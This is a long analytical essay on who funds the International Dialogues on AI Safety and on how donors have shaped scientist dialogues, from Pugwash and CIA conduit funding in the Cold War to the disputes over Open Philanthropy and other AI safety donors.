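The Chinese contribution is clearest at the Shanghai meeting, where both local partners were research institutes. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, who helped start IDAIS, is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also attended.

The hosts also gave the scientists access to people in power. After their technical sessions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as they had done in Beijing the year before. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other leading experts, a meeting the Safe AI Forum could hardly have secured with money. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the experts as guests of the World AI Conference (WAIC), which opened in the city two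 days later.

The timing probably also saved money. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes WAIC as China's flagship AI event, opened that year by the premier, Li Qiang, and as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. A scientist already coming to the conference didn't need a second air fare to attend the dialogue. The SADS committee saved on fares in a similar way in 1969.

Chinese institutions have also set up their own body for this kind of contact, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance (I-AIIG) names eight of the association's founders, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and both Shanghai hosts. People from seven of the eight have signed at least one IDAIS statement. The association calls itself a platform for dialogue with AI safety institutions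 abroad, so foreign organisers now have an obvious Chinese counterpart, much as Pugwash had in the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

A more official body, the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, has said it is ready to organise more expert dialogues on AI. The institute conducts unofficial diplomacy and has close ties to the foreign ministry. Its speaker made the offer at a Tsinghua forum during WAIC, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG.

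This evidence doesn't show how much the Chinese side spends. The arrangement is most likely similar to the Soviet one, in which each side's institutions paid their own people's salaries and the hosts covered some local costs. Whatever the arrangement, Chinese universities contribute staff time, because they employ most of the Chinese scientists who attend. The published $2.7 million therefore covers only Western spending, and possibly not all of it.

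### What foreign donors may pay for in China

Foreign charities that want to hold a meeting in Beijing must follow China's Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organizations, in force since January 2017. The law covers foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits that work on the mainland, and gives them two legal ways to operate there.

A charity that wants a permanent presence in China must find a Chinese government-approved body to supervise it and then register an office with the police. The procedure for a single event is simpler, but the charity needs a Chinese partner, which may be a state agency, a public institution or a recognised social organisation. The partner obtains any approvals it needs and files the plans with the police at least fifteen days ahead. The activity can last up to a year. The partner must receive any foreign money for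 the activity through its own bank account, account for it separately and spend it only on the stated purpose.

The law also bars people and organisations on the mainland from taking money from a foreign charity that has neither registered nor filed. Packard can give $300,000 to an American charity without any Chinese involvement, but if the charity wants to spend some of it in Shanghai, a Chinese institution will normally have to handle that part.

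The law expressly welcomes work in science, technology and education. It forbids foreign charities to fund profit-making or political activities, but it does not define "political". A workshop on how to test AI models is plainly science. A statement that governments should agree on red lines is harder to classify, and much would depend on whether the Chinese partner was comfortable with it. The partner and the officials above it therefore have some control over a meeting, even when foreigners pay for all of it.

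Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals, and institutes of science and engineering are exempt from the law and follow other state rules. A university such as Oxford could probably use this exemption. It is less clear whether the Safe AI Forum could, since it is a charity that works on policy.

A short IDAIS meeting fits the procedure for single events well. In Shanghai, the two institutes were natural candidates for partner. IDAIS doesn't name a Chinese host in its account of the Beijing meeting, but three senior figures from BAAI signed the statement there, so BAAI may have been the partner.

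### Other channels

Chinese and Western specialists also talk about AI outside IDAIS. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began a dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security about four years before the first IDAIS meeting. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode with Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of experience in such talks. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, has brought American and Chinese AI specialists together in Geneva. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, held its own forum on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2025. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed that year's IDAIS statement.

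These channels need different amounts of new money. Brookings was a century old when its AI dialogue began, and it has offices, staff and China specialists whether or not the next round takes place. The talks on biological weapons that the National Academy of Sciences planned in the 1980s cost little for the same reason. Concordia could use a conference that already had a venue and attendees. The Safe AI Forum developed around IDAIS, so donors to the dialogues have had to pay for an organisation as well as for meetings.

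Brookings, the Shaikh Group and Concordia host talks but may each rely on their own donors to pay for them. Western money also supports related work. Tallinn's fund recommended $219,000 in 2024 and $719,000 in 2025 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group. The 2025 sum is more than any single grant he is known to have given IDAIS, although $239,000 of it depended on matching gifts.

### IDAIS and Pugwash compared

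Karnofsky puts the budget that Feld's group wanted in 1963 at about $410,000 in 2019 dollars. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 30 per cent since 2019, so the equivalent in 2026 is about $530,000.

IDAIS's yearly income can only be estimated. The $2.7 million comes to about $675,000 a year if it covers the four calendar years from 2023 to 2026, or closer to $900,000 if most of it covers the last three. Any unpublished gifts would raise both estimates.

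| | American Pugwash group, early 1960s | IDAIS, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget or income | $50,000 wanted in 1963, or about $530,000 in 2026 dollars | About $675,000 to $900,000 in known grants |
| Money actually received | About $21,000 in 1964, or some $220,000 in 2026 dollars | As above, if Tallinn paid the full $580,000 |
| Main uses | Air fares and a share of the London office | Meetings, staff, research and advice to other groups |
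| Known donors | Six small ones in the 1962 accounts | Three |

On these figures, IDAIS has 1.3 to 1.7 times the money Feld hoped for and at least three times what he received in 1964. But Feld's budget paid only for the American part of Pugwash, while the Safe AI Forum runs the whole IDAIS series. IDAIS doesn't bear all of its costs, though, since the hosts of its meetings and the participants' employers must cover some of them.

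Staff probably account for much of the difference, since Pugwash's officers served unpaid. By September 2024 the Forum had at least four staff: an executive director, a managing director and two policy researchers, all of whom signed the Venice statement. Four professional salaries could easily use up half its known income. The meetings are similar in size to the early Pugwash ones. Between 19 and 32 people, including staff, signed each of the first four IDAIS statements, and 22 scientists met at Pugwash in 1957.

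The known grants average about $540,000 for each of the five meetings, close to Feld's whole budget for a year. That is a fair measure of what donors have spent per dialogue, but a poor estimate of what three days in London cost, because the grants also pay for the Forum's research and the months of work between meetings.

The sources of the money differ more than the amounts do. Feld relied on small gifts from people and foundations with little in common. The Danforth Foundation's money, for instance, came from animal feed and the Carnegie Endowment's from steel. IDAIS's known donors all got their wealth from computing. Packard's comes from Hewlett-Packard, and Moskovitz's mainly from Facebook. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

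They also had views on AI risk before they funded the dialogues. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy made its grant to FAR.AI under a programme on global catastrophic risks. Packard is the least committed of the three, since most of its giving is unrelated to AI, but it says its 2026 grant is to help scientists collaborate on "mitigating risks from AI". Ford had found Pugwash too political in 1960, whereas IDAIS's donors have given at least partly because they already agreed with the scientists that the danger was real.

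## How much does a funder shape what is discussed and who attends?

Funders' influence is hard to detect at IDAIS because a donor who already agrees with the scientists has little reason to give them instructions. It was also hard to detect in the Cold War, because funders exerted most of it before invitations went out.

### Conditions, seats and staff

Conditions on a gift are the easiest form of influence to see. Eaton required the scientists to meet at his lodge, which affected their publicity far more than their programme. Ford apparently wanted the American Pugwash group to replace Rabinowitch, but the group kept him and Ford still helped to pay for the Stowe conferences. Recipients can also depart from a condition once they have the money. In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation offered to pay for new university posts in science and security if the universities would fund them afterwards,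 but many used the grants for posts they already had.

Donors who attend a meeting hear things that a grant report would leave out, and those who help plan it can also influence who is invited. Shepard Stone of Ford sat on the planning group for Dartmouth. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, belonged to the National Academy committee that Carnegie supported. Scholars disagree about whether this is a problem. In the late 2010s Cornell's peace studies institute considered applying for a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports critics of American military intervention. Members had heard that Koch representatives took part in the seminars they funded. Some disliked the idea, while others thought the visitors might learn something. The institute decided not to apply, partly because the foundation had a reputation for attaching political conditions to its grants.

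A funder can also exert influence less visibly by controlling the secretariat, whose staff keep the list of names and write the first draft of nearly everything. While Betty Royon was working for both Eaton and the scientists, some past participants received news of Eaton's campaigns as well as conference papers.

A shortage of money can also change who attends, without anyone intending it. The Continuing Committee tried to help scientists who could not otherwise pay their fares. Open Philanthropy notes in its work on the history of philanthropy that the committee had too little money for this, and fewer scientists came from remote countries as a result.

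### Choosing proposals, and guessing what donors want

Funders have more power over which dialogues exist than over what people say in them. Ford preferred Dartmouth and SADS to Pugwash for several years, and it could do so without changing any group's agenda. MacArthur made a similar choice about research. Between 1987 and 2021 it gave more than $20 million to Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which worked mainly within Cold War theories of deterrence. In 2022 MacArthur decided to fund a network of scholars to rethink nuclear deterrence, and it gave the work to the same project. Harvard had the staff and experience, but MacArthur was asking people to question ideas that much of their own work depended on.

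An AI safety proposal may have to satisfy both Coefficient Giving's staff, who recommend grants, and Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, which decides whether to make them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures sometimes turns down opportunities the staff consider outstanding, such as funding conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

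Applicants also try to guess what a foundation will accept. These guesses leave almost no trace in its files, so historians who count its letters of refusal miss the proposals that applicants never wrote. Thomas Cochran first decided to include the Soviet test site in his monitoring plan because of such a guess, and including it improved his project. Bernard Feld guessed in 1966 that Ford would not pay for a study group with Chinese scientists, which may have discouraged one that Ford would have considered.

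### From disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers"

In one case, a funder's staff directly changed what was discussed. Judith Reppy of Cornell and Catherine Kelleher, both security scholars, had been running a project on Global Zero, the idea of eliminating all nuclear weapons. The idea had become respectable in 2007, when four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, endorsed it. Carnegie gave Kelleher the first grant. She and Reppy organised a course in the Italian Alps and edited a book, *Getting to Zero*, published in 2011.

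In 2015 Reppy and Kelleher applied to MacArthur for money to continue. MacArthur's staff told them to change the focus from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". They went ahead on those terms, and in 2017 they produced a summary report for MacArthur, *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*.

The two subjects overlap because any route to zero passes through a period when each side has a few hundred weapons or fewer, and a government might then be more tempted to strike first or to cheat. The economist Thomas Schelling had raised similar doubts about abolition in 2009. MacArthur's staff may have thought the narrower question more useful or more likely to interest officials. The story comes from the applicants' side, so it may leave out some of the staff's reasons.

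Even so, the change was substantial. A project on disarmament is about how to get rid of the weapons, and it would naturally include people who think deterrence is immoral or unnecessary. In a project on stability, participants can take deterrence for granted and discuss how to keep it working with smaller arsenals. MacArthur could therefore affect who seemed relevant without vetoing a speaker. Readers could not have known from the finished report's title that its organisers had first asked for something else.

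### Did the big foundations serve American power?

The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar would see this as normal behaviour for a large foundation. In *The “Big 3” Foundations and American Global Power*, he argues that the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations publicly supported self-determination and economic development for every nation while their actions helped neocolonialism to continue. His book *Foundations of the American Century* (2012) makes this argument at length.

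According to a review by the historian Nicole Sackley (2014), in *The Power Elite*, Parmar first shows that the foundations' trustees came from the same universities, law firms and company boards as the people who made foreign policy, and that some moved between the two. He then describes how the foundations helped turn educated Americans away from isolationism in the 1930s and 1940s. After the war, he says, they contributed mainly by building international networks of scholars, through which foreign intellectuals came to share the outlook of American policymakers. The foundations could do this while encouraging frank debate. Guests at the seminars they paid for in Salzburg and at Harvard were free to criticise the United States, which presumably made the hosts more persuasive.

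McGeorge Bundy's career, which took him from Harvard to the White House and then to Ford, fits this account almost perfectly. Ford's grants to the university centres also fit, because they funded work on arms control, a more conservative cause than disarmament. During the negotiations of the 1970s, each superpower continued to add thousands of nuclear weapons. Foundations that trained arms control experts were helping the government to manage the arms race, whatever the experts privately hoped.

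Sackley has the best reply, which is that Parmar infers too much from the fact that foundation leaders and officials belonged to the same elite. She accepts that they did, and says historians already took it for granted. But she argues that Parmar pays little attention to disagreements inside the foundations, or to foreign scholars who had their own aims, and that he can interpret almost any grant as an attempt to absorb opposition. After the 1973 coup in Chile, for example, Ford looked for posts abroad for the economists it had supported, who were in danger from the new regime. Parmar thinks Ford was preserving its network. Sackley suggests that the coup had left Ford defending an economic model that was losing favour, which would make it a poor example of a foundation aligned with those in power.

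The scientist dialogues support much of her objection. Ford could not choose the Soviet scientists, let alone absorb them. It also kept helping Pugwash after the State Department complained about the conferences' statements. But a weaker version of Parmar's argument is still plausible, that the foundations mostly stayed within the range of opinion Washington considered respectable. The preference for Doty over Rabinowitch fits that version, and so does MacArthur's response to Reppy and Kelleher.

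William Inboden, a critic on the right, concedes that the networks existed. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Conspiracy Philanthropy*, he complains that Parmar assumes American power did harm and ignores the Soviet threat. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't show that the foundations were neutral, since a foundation can take sides in a good cause.

### CIA money in the 1960s

Some foundations also secretly passed on government money. On 31 August 1964 Wright Patman, a Texas congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, announced that the CIA had used the J. M. Kaplan Fund as a conduit. He named eight other funds that had given the Kaplan Fund money.

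Journalists uncovered the rest largely from tax forms, according to *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (Warner, 1999), a secret history written for the agency's staff. Foundations' tax returns were open to the public, and some foundations mistakenly listed the donors who had reimbursed them. In 1964 the Rabb Foundation received $6,000 from one of Patman's eight funds and gave the National Student Association $6,000 to clear a debt. The magazine *Ramparts* noticed matching sums like these and published the story in early 1967. Newspapers soon found many more cases, naming more than 225 institutions as direct or indirect recipients, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review.

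In 1976, a U.S. Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies reported on 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations, excluding Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, had made between 1963 and 1966. The CIA had helped fund at least 108 of them, including nearly half of the grants for international activities and more than a third of those in the physical, life and social sciences.

None of these accounts identifies a meeting of American and Soviet scientists that the CIA paid for. Cassata (2020), reviewing Audra Wolfe's book *Freedom's Laboratory*, says that the press reports of 1967 did not include scientific organisations, although many scientists had dealt with groups that the reports did name. The Senate committee's closest example is an unnamed international exchange programme, run by a group of American universities and partly supported by the CIA. The description would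 fit the Inter-University Committee that Ford funded, but also other programmes.

The Senate figures could not have settled the question anyway. They left out Ford, which funded SADS and the Dartmouth meeting, and most of the known gifts to the American Pugwash group were $5,000 or less, well below the committee's threshold. None of the conduits Warner names is among the six small donors in the group's 1962 accounts. But censors removed many names from his history before the agency released it, and the source of about $20,000 of that year's Pugwash balance is unknown.

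Ford's relations with the CIA are disputed. Transatlantic Perspectives' *Ford Foundation* reports that the banker John McCloy and a consultant, Richard Bissell, arranged for Ford money to go to CIA fronts and for CIA money to pass through Ford. McCloy became Ford's chairman in 1958, two years before it paid for Dartmouth. Schwartz's *The Ford Foundation, Little Magazines and The CIA* (2014) examines two literary magazines that Ford supported in the 1950s and finds confusion and office politics but little sign of a strategy. Its evidence is a reason not to assume that the CIA was behind every anti-communist grant, but it has little bearing on the disarmament talks.

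A grant from a known CIA conduit did not necessarily contain CIA money. The Harvard Crimson reported that an internal Harvard inquiry found conduit foundations had given the university $456,000 between 1960 and 1966. These foundations also had money of their own, so nobody could show that CIA money had reached Harvard. The Kaplan Fund helped pay for NRDC's seismic stations more than twenty years after Patman had exposed it as a conduit, and nothing links that gift to the CIA.

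The CIA had little need to pay for access to Pugwash, because its officers could question American scientists informally when they came home. Cassata describes the conferences as a reliable back channel for diplomats and intelligence officers on both sides.

The CIA's work with students shows what covert funding of East–West meetings could lead to. From 1952 it paid for the international activities of the National Student Association, and only two of the association's officers were supposed to know. It used summer seminars to spot promising students and then promoted them for office. It also sponsored more than 250 Americans to attend youth festivals in Moscow, Vienna and Helsinki, and gave them tasks such as reporting on the Soviet delegates. CIA officials said they were only helping students to express their own views, which was mostly true at first. But the other delegates did not know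 who was sponsoring the Americans they met.

### Donors who invested in AI companies

Two of IDAIS's three published donors have also invested in the industry that the dialogues discuss. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million round announced in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn had also invested early in DeepMind, which Google later bought. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so any shares that early investors have kept now have a public market price. An endowment could also own a little of the company through an index fund.

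Such a stake could push a donor either way. International limits on dangerous AI systems would apply to Anthropic and might cost it sales. They might also protect it, if smaller rivals could not afford to comply or if Chinese companies accepted restrictions that slowed them down. Tallinn lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his funding priorities. If he cared only about his shares, he would be unlikely to pay for a campaign to slow the industry.

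A participant from a Chinese laboratory might reasonably want to know whether the meeting's funders would gain if her laboratory agreed to hold back. A list of grants won't tell her, because it shows only what donors gave away. The organisers could answer her by asking donors to declare their holdings, much as medical journals ask authors to do.

### Do the donors narrow the agenda?

IDAIS exists to discuss extreme risks, and its main donors give money to reduce them. People who wanted a similar dialogue on job losses, discrimination or facial recognition would probably need other funders.

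But the scientists held these views themselves. Two of the four convenors of the first meeting were Chinese, so people on both sides chose the subject. The participants in London drafted their own statement. At least $1.2 million of the known $2.7 million in grants was general or core support, which the organisers could spend as they thought best. In the MacArthur case, by contrast, the scholars wanted one project and the staff asked for another.

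The donors still mattered even though the scientists agreed, since Tallinn and Open Philanthropy could have supported scientists with other concerns. They probably found a dialogue whose agenda they liked and made it larger and more frequent than it would otherwise have been. The scientists would be free to discuss unemployment next year, but they might then have trouble renewing their grants.

China's rules probably narrow the agenda in the same direction, because foreign charities are not allowed to fund anything there that the authorities consider political. Discussing how to stop an AI system from helping someone make a virus is fairly safe under such a rule, but discussing state surveillance is not. Even a donor with much broader interests might find extreme risks the easiest subject on which to bring the two sides together.

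### Do the usual safeguards work?

Having several donors is the most common protection. Seven foundations funded the National Academy committee in the mid-1980s, and no single one could easily have closed it down. IDAIS has three known donors, but Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together gave 83 per cent of the published money. Their giving also overlaps elsewhere. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz both supported Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that uses the same selection method as Tallinn's fund. Having two donors with similar views protects a dialogue if one runs short of money, but it does less to protect the dialogue's independence.

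Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. In 2025 it published about $400 million of AI safety grants, more than ten times what Tallinn's fund gave. A research institute that loses such a funder may not find another, but a dialogue costs so little that a donor of moderate size could replace most of the money.

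A cap on any one donor's share is stricter. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Based on the published figures, Open Philanthropy's share of the IDAIS money was 43 per cent, which is within that limit, but it would be 55 per cent if Tallinn's uncertain $580,000 never arrived.

A cap also reduces the largest donor's power partly by shifting some of it to the next largest. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its income, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving presents this as a good reason for new donors to give, since their money goes twice as far. But if a group is already at its limit and a second donor withdraws $200,000, the group could lose $400,000 in total.

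The CIA scandal is the best argument for publishing grants. Many of the recipients did not know where their money came from, and journalists found out because the foundations' tax returns were public. Disclosure can still depend on whether the funder wants it. When the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for a Cornell professor's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, the programme officer asked him not to acknowledge the support. A published grant also does not show what happened before it was made. The record of MacArthur's payment for a project on stability would show the amount and the purpose, but not the earlier proposal for a project on disarmament.

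A rule against donors attending would have excluded Stone from Dartmouth and Hamburg from the National Academy committee. It would protect participants who worry about speaking frankly in front of the person who decides on their next grant. But some donors are useful members. Hamburg knew the subject and later helped bring the Harvard study of the Soviet arsenal to Senators Nunn and Lugar. The rule is also awkward for an operating foundation such as the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting in its own building.

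Frank Long, who founded Cornell's peace studies programme and took part in both Pugwash and SADS, had a more drastic rule. He would accept money from a fortune that had done harm only after its founder had died. The founder could then no longer ask for a seat or call the director, although the foundation's staff still could. Of the three published donors to IDAIS, only the Packard Foundation has no living founders.

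None of these measures deals with renewal, when a funder has most power over an existing dialogue. MacArthur came closest to solving that problem in 1984, when it gave the National Academy ten years of funding up front. For a decade, the Academy's staff had no reason to wonder what MacArthur would like to hear. Few donors have been willing to give up so much control. At the other extreme, Packard has made twelve-month grants to IDAIS.

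### Private money facing state institutions

Private donors could influence only one side of most Cold War meetings. Ford paid for the American part of SADS, while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences records that the Soviet Academy's vice-president secured Soviet cooperation. The Soviet government chose its participants and told them what it wanted, which gave it more control than any American foundation had. American scientists who disliked Ford's terms could look for another donor or pay their own fare, but Soviet scientists needed permission to leave the country.

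The American side was less private than it looked, though. By Cassata's account, Bentley Glass and Eugene Rabinowitch favoured closer relations between Pugwash and the State Department because they thought technical work on arms control was apolitical and would have more effect with official connections. The chemist Linus Pauling thought Pugwash would be effective only if it stayed completely separate from the state. Glass and Rabinowitch, two of the three men who publicly broke with Eaton in 1960, objected much more to a private patron's politics than to the government's, and a Soviet observer might have wondered how independent they were. After 1967, such an observer also had good reason to doubt that money from private American sources was always private.

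The same doubts could arise in China, because most of the Chinese scientists who attend IDAIS work for universities and research institutes that answer to the state. Western donors can decide whether to pay for another meeting, but not which Chinese scientists may come or what they may sign. Chinese officials have no say in which Western scientists receive support. In practice each side's sponsors have a veto, so the agenda is limited to topics that neither opposes.

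When a foreign charity funds a single event in China, its money has to pass through its Chinese partner's account, so Chinese officials can see how much it spends locally and on what. The foreign donors have no similar right to see the Chinese institutions' budget for the same meeting.

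## When does a donor make a dialogue look partisan?

In April 1952, five years before the first Pugwash conference, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, to find out which American foundations were paying for "un-American and subversive activities". The committee sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations and interviewed over 200 people, but it had less than six months and could look closely at only a few of the largest foundations. Its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) sorted the public's complaints into twelve questions. Some concerned Communists, tax avoidance or the number of trustees who lived in the north-east, and one was whether foundations had "favored internationalism".

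The members concluded that Communists had captured a few small foundations and obtained some grants from others, though only a very small share of the total. Their most embarrassing example was Alger Hiss, who had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace before a jury convicted him of perjury in a Soviet espionage case. They found nothing he had done in that job to help the Communist cause. They wrote that "on balance the record of the foundations is good" and recommended a law requiring all foundations to publish their grants.

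The members were even more favourable towards internationalism. Ford's officers had said openly that promoting peace was one of the foundation's main aims and that international cooperation was the best way to do it. The members approved, noting that the foundations' political work abroad mostly supported American participation in the United Nations, which was government policy. The same defence would have covered Ford's later exchanges with Soviet universities, which the State Department had negotiated, but not a donor who disagreed with the government, as Eaton soon did.

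The inquiry did not satisfy B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican who had sat on Cox's committee. He obtained his own committee, which began hearings in May 1954. The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* reports that the committee's research director, Norman Dodd, accused Ford of supporting communism and socialist propaganda. The complaints extended beyond foreign policy, with other witnesses attacking the Kinsey Report on sexual behaviour and a study of American race relations.

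The Capital Research Center points out that Reece's report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax-exempt foundations* (1954), came out 18 days after the Senate condemned Joseph McCarthy, and that only the three Republicans on the five-member committee signed it. They wrote that the foundations had promoted a "globalism" that damaged American foreign policy and reflected "a collectivist point of view". In *Foundations in U.S.* (1954), a wire story in New Zealand's Press, the Ford Foundation's president, Rowan Gaither, said the committee had ignored fair play, and Dean Rusk of the Rockefeller Foundation said it had accepted "flimsy allegations" as fact. Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat on the committee, agreed with Gaither and Rusk and wrote a dissent.

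In a 1958 book defending the Reece Committee's work, its lawyer, René Wormser, warned that political activity "endangers the future of the foundation as an institution" (quoted in Philanthropy Daily). Two years later Ford turned down Pugwash as too political. Nothing shows that Ford's officers were thinking of the hearings, and they paid for the Dartmouth meeting the same year. But Congress had already investigated the foundation twice, and they had good reason to avoid a third inquiry.

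### Arms control donors and the "anti-defense lobby"

In 1979 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a series on what it called the anti-defense lobby. *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1* (Poole, 1979) examined the Center for Defense Information, a research group led by retired admiral Gene LaRocque. The group opposed new weapons such as the B-1 bomber and supported SALT, the American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms.

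Poole traced the group's money. Stewart Mott, an heir to the General Motors fortune, had bought a house next to the Senate offices for $375,000 and rented most of it to the Fund for Peace, the group's parent body, and to related organisations. Since 1972 foundations had given the Fund and its projects at least $2.3 million. The Field Foundation supplied 47 per cent of that and the Compton Foundation 36 per cent.

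Much of Poole's case rests on who sat on boards with whom. For example, a former president of the Fund had attended a 1976 disarmament conference in Helsinki that Poole linked to the World Peace Council, a Soviet front. Poole also reprinted a 1974 list of the Fund's trustees, which includes Norman Cousins, who arranged the first Dartmouth meeting, and Jerome Wiesner, who had gone to Pugwash conferences. But Poole complained mainly about campaigns against American weapons and gave much less attention to meetings with Soviet scientists. That December, *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 3* (Poole, 1979) turned to a national coalition that campaigned for a "demilitarized" foreign policy.

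LaRocque had made it easy for critics to call his group partisan. It called itself non-partisan, but in 1972 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who challenged the military would have a liberal bent. He said he did not expect money from people like the conservative senator Barry Goldwater, "and I don't think I want any".

The usual defence was that arms control had support in both parties. The group quoted two senators, the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson III, who agreed that the country needed an independent, privately funded source of military information. It also said that 85 senators' offices had asked for its newsletter, though asking for a newsletter doesn't show agreement with it. Government policy is better evidence. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed the first SALT agreements, and the Nunn–Lugar programme was named after a Democrat and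 a Republican. Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, who endorsed the abolition of nuclear weapons in 2007, had also both served Republican presidents.

The defence is weaker for the nuclear freeze, the campaign of the early 1980s to stop both superpowers from building more weapons. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a conservative-leaning donors' association, reports that Ford and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million on anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. Joan Kroc, whose money came from McDonald's, later paid for newspaper advertisements calling for disarmament. The Democrats put the language of the freeze into their 1984 platform. In another entry, the Roundtable calls the whole disarmament movement "a product of philanthropy" and notes that one of its oldest groups, the Council for a Livable World, steers donations to candidates. These facts support a charge of partisanship much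 better than Poole's lists of trustees.

Four of the funders the Roundtable names, Carnegie, Ford, MacArthur and Ploughshares, also paid for meetings or joint projects with Soviet scientists. The Roundtable leaves those meetings and projects out of both entries. Conservative critics seem to have cared much more about money that could change votes in Congress than about closed meetings in Moscow, which changed very few.

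### Hiding, refusing and balancing

A foundation can try to avoid a partisan label by keeping a grant quiet, but asking for silence can look worse than the grant would have. The Smith Richardson Foundation asked the Cornell professor not to acknowledge its grant. Its reasons are unknown, but it may have wanted to protect him from colleagues who distrusted conservative money, or it may not have wanted to be associated with him. He later described the request in print and wondered whether this counted as secret funding.

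Refusing the money is a cleaner solution but leaves less to spend. The Koch foundations spent about $25 million between 2015 and 2019 on university centres for international security. They were well to the right of most donors in this field, but many scholars on the left shared their opposition to American military interventions. Cornell's peace institute, which is named after Judith Reppy, still decided not to apply. Reppy quoted the institute's founder, Frank Long, on the subject: "those who lie down with dogs wake up with fleas".

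Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from Koch in 2017. Steven Miller, who directs a security programme at Harvard, argued that if Harvard's scholars refused the money, it would go to less competent or less scrupulous people. His argument is reasonable for a university with enough other donors to do without Koch's support, but it could also justify taking almost anyone's money.

Two donors with opposite reputations can also give together. In 2019 the liberal financier George Soros and the Koch network backed a new think tank, the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, to oppose the long wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. Critics could hardly call it a front for either party. They attacked its positions instead, especially when several of its scholars opposed military aid to Ukraine and favoured negotiations. Balanced funding protected the institute from the charge of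 partisanship but not from the charge of being soft on a rival power, which would matter more to a dialogue with Russian or Chinese scientists.

Coefficient Giving would find this kind of balance hard to achieve, because Good Ventures has turned down proposals to fund conservative groups.

### The dispute over AI safety donors

The first large public dispute about AI safety money came in October 2023, the same month as the first IDAIS meeting. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to create, and the first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. It had also given $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation that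 spring and $97 million since 2019 to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

Few of the critics accused the donors of favouring a party, and the fellows worked for senators of both. Fortune (2023) summed up the charge as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would worry about extinction and neglect the harm AI was already doing. She also thought that licences for advanced AI, which some of the funded experts supported, would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to the president of one of those companies, Anthropic. A former congressman, David Skaggs, compared the fellowships to a pro-Israel lobby using a foundation to place foreign policy staff in Congress.

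Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He said that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. Horizon's director said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, while also promising ideological diversity. Levine declined to say how much the fellowships had cost since the first grant, which left the complaint about secrecy unanswered.

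By 2025 critics in the government were accusing the same donors of nearly the opposite. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture. She had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good they can. Her list included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose fortunes are two of the three known to support IDAIS. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder on it.

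Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China and 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money". The two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap, and Sacks gave evidence only that the money existed. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum recognised the risks.

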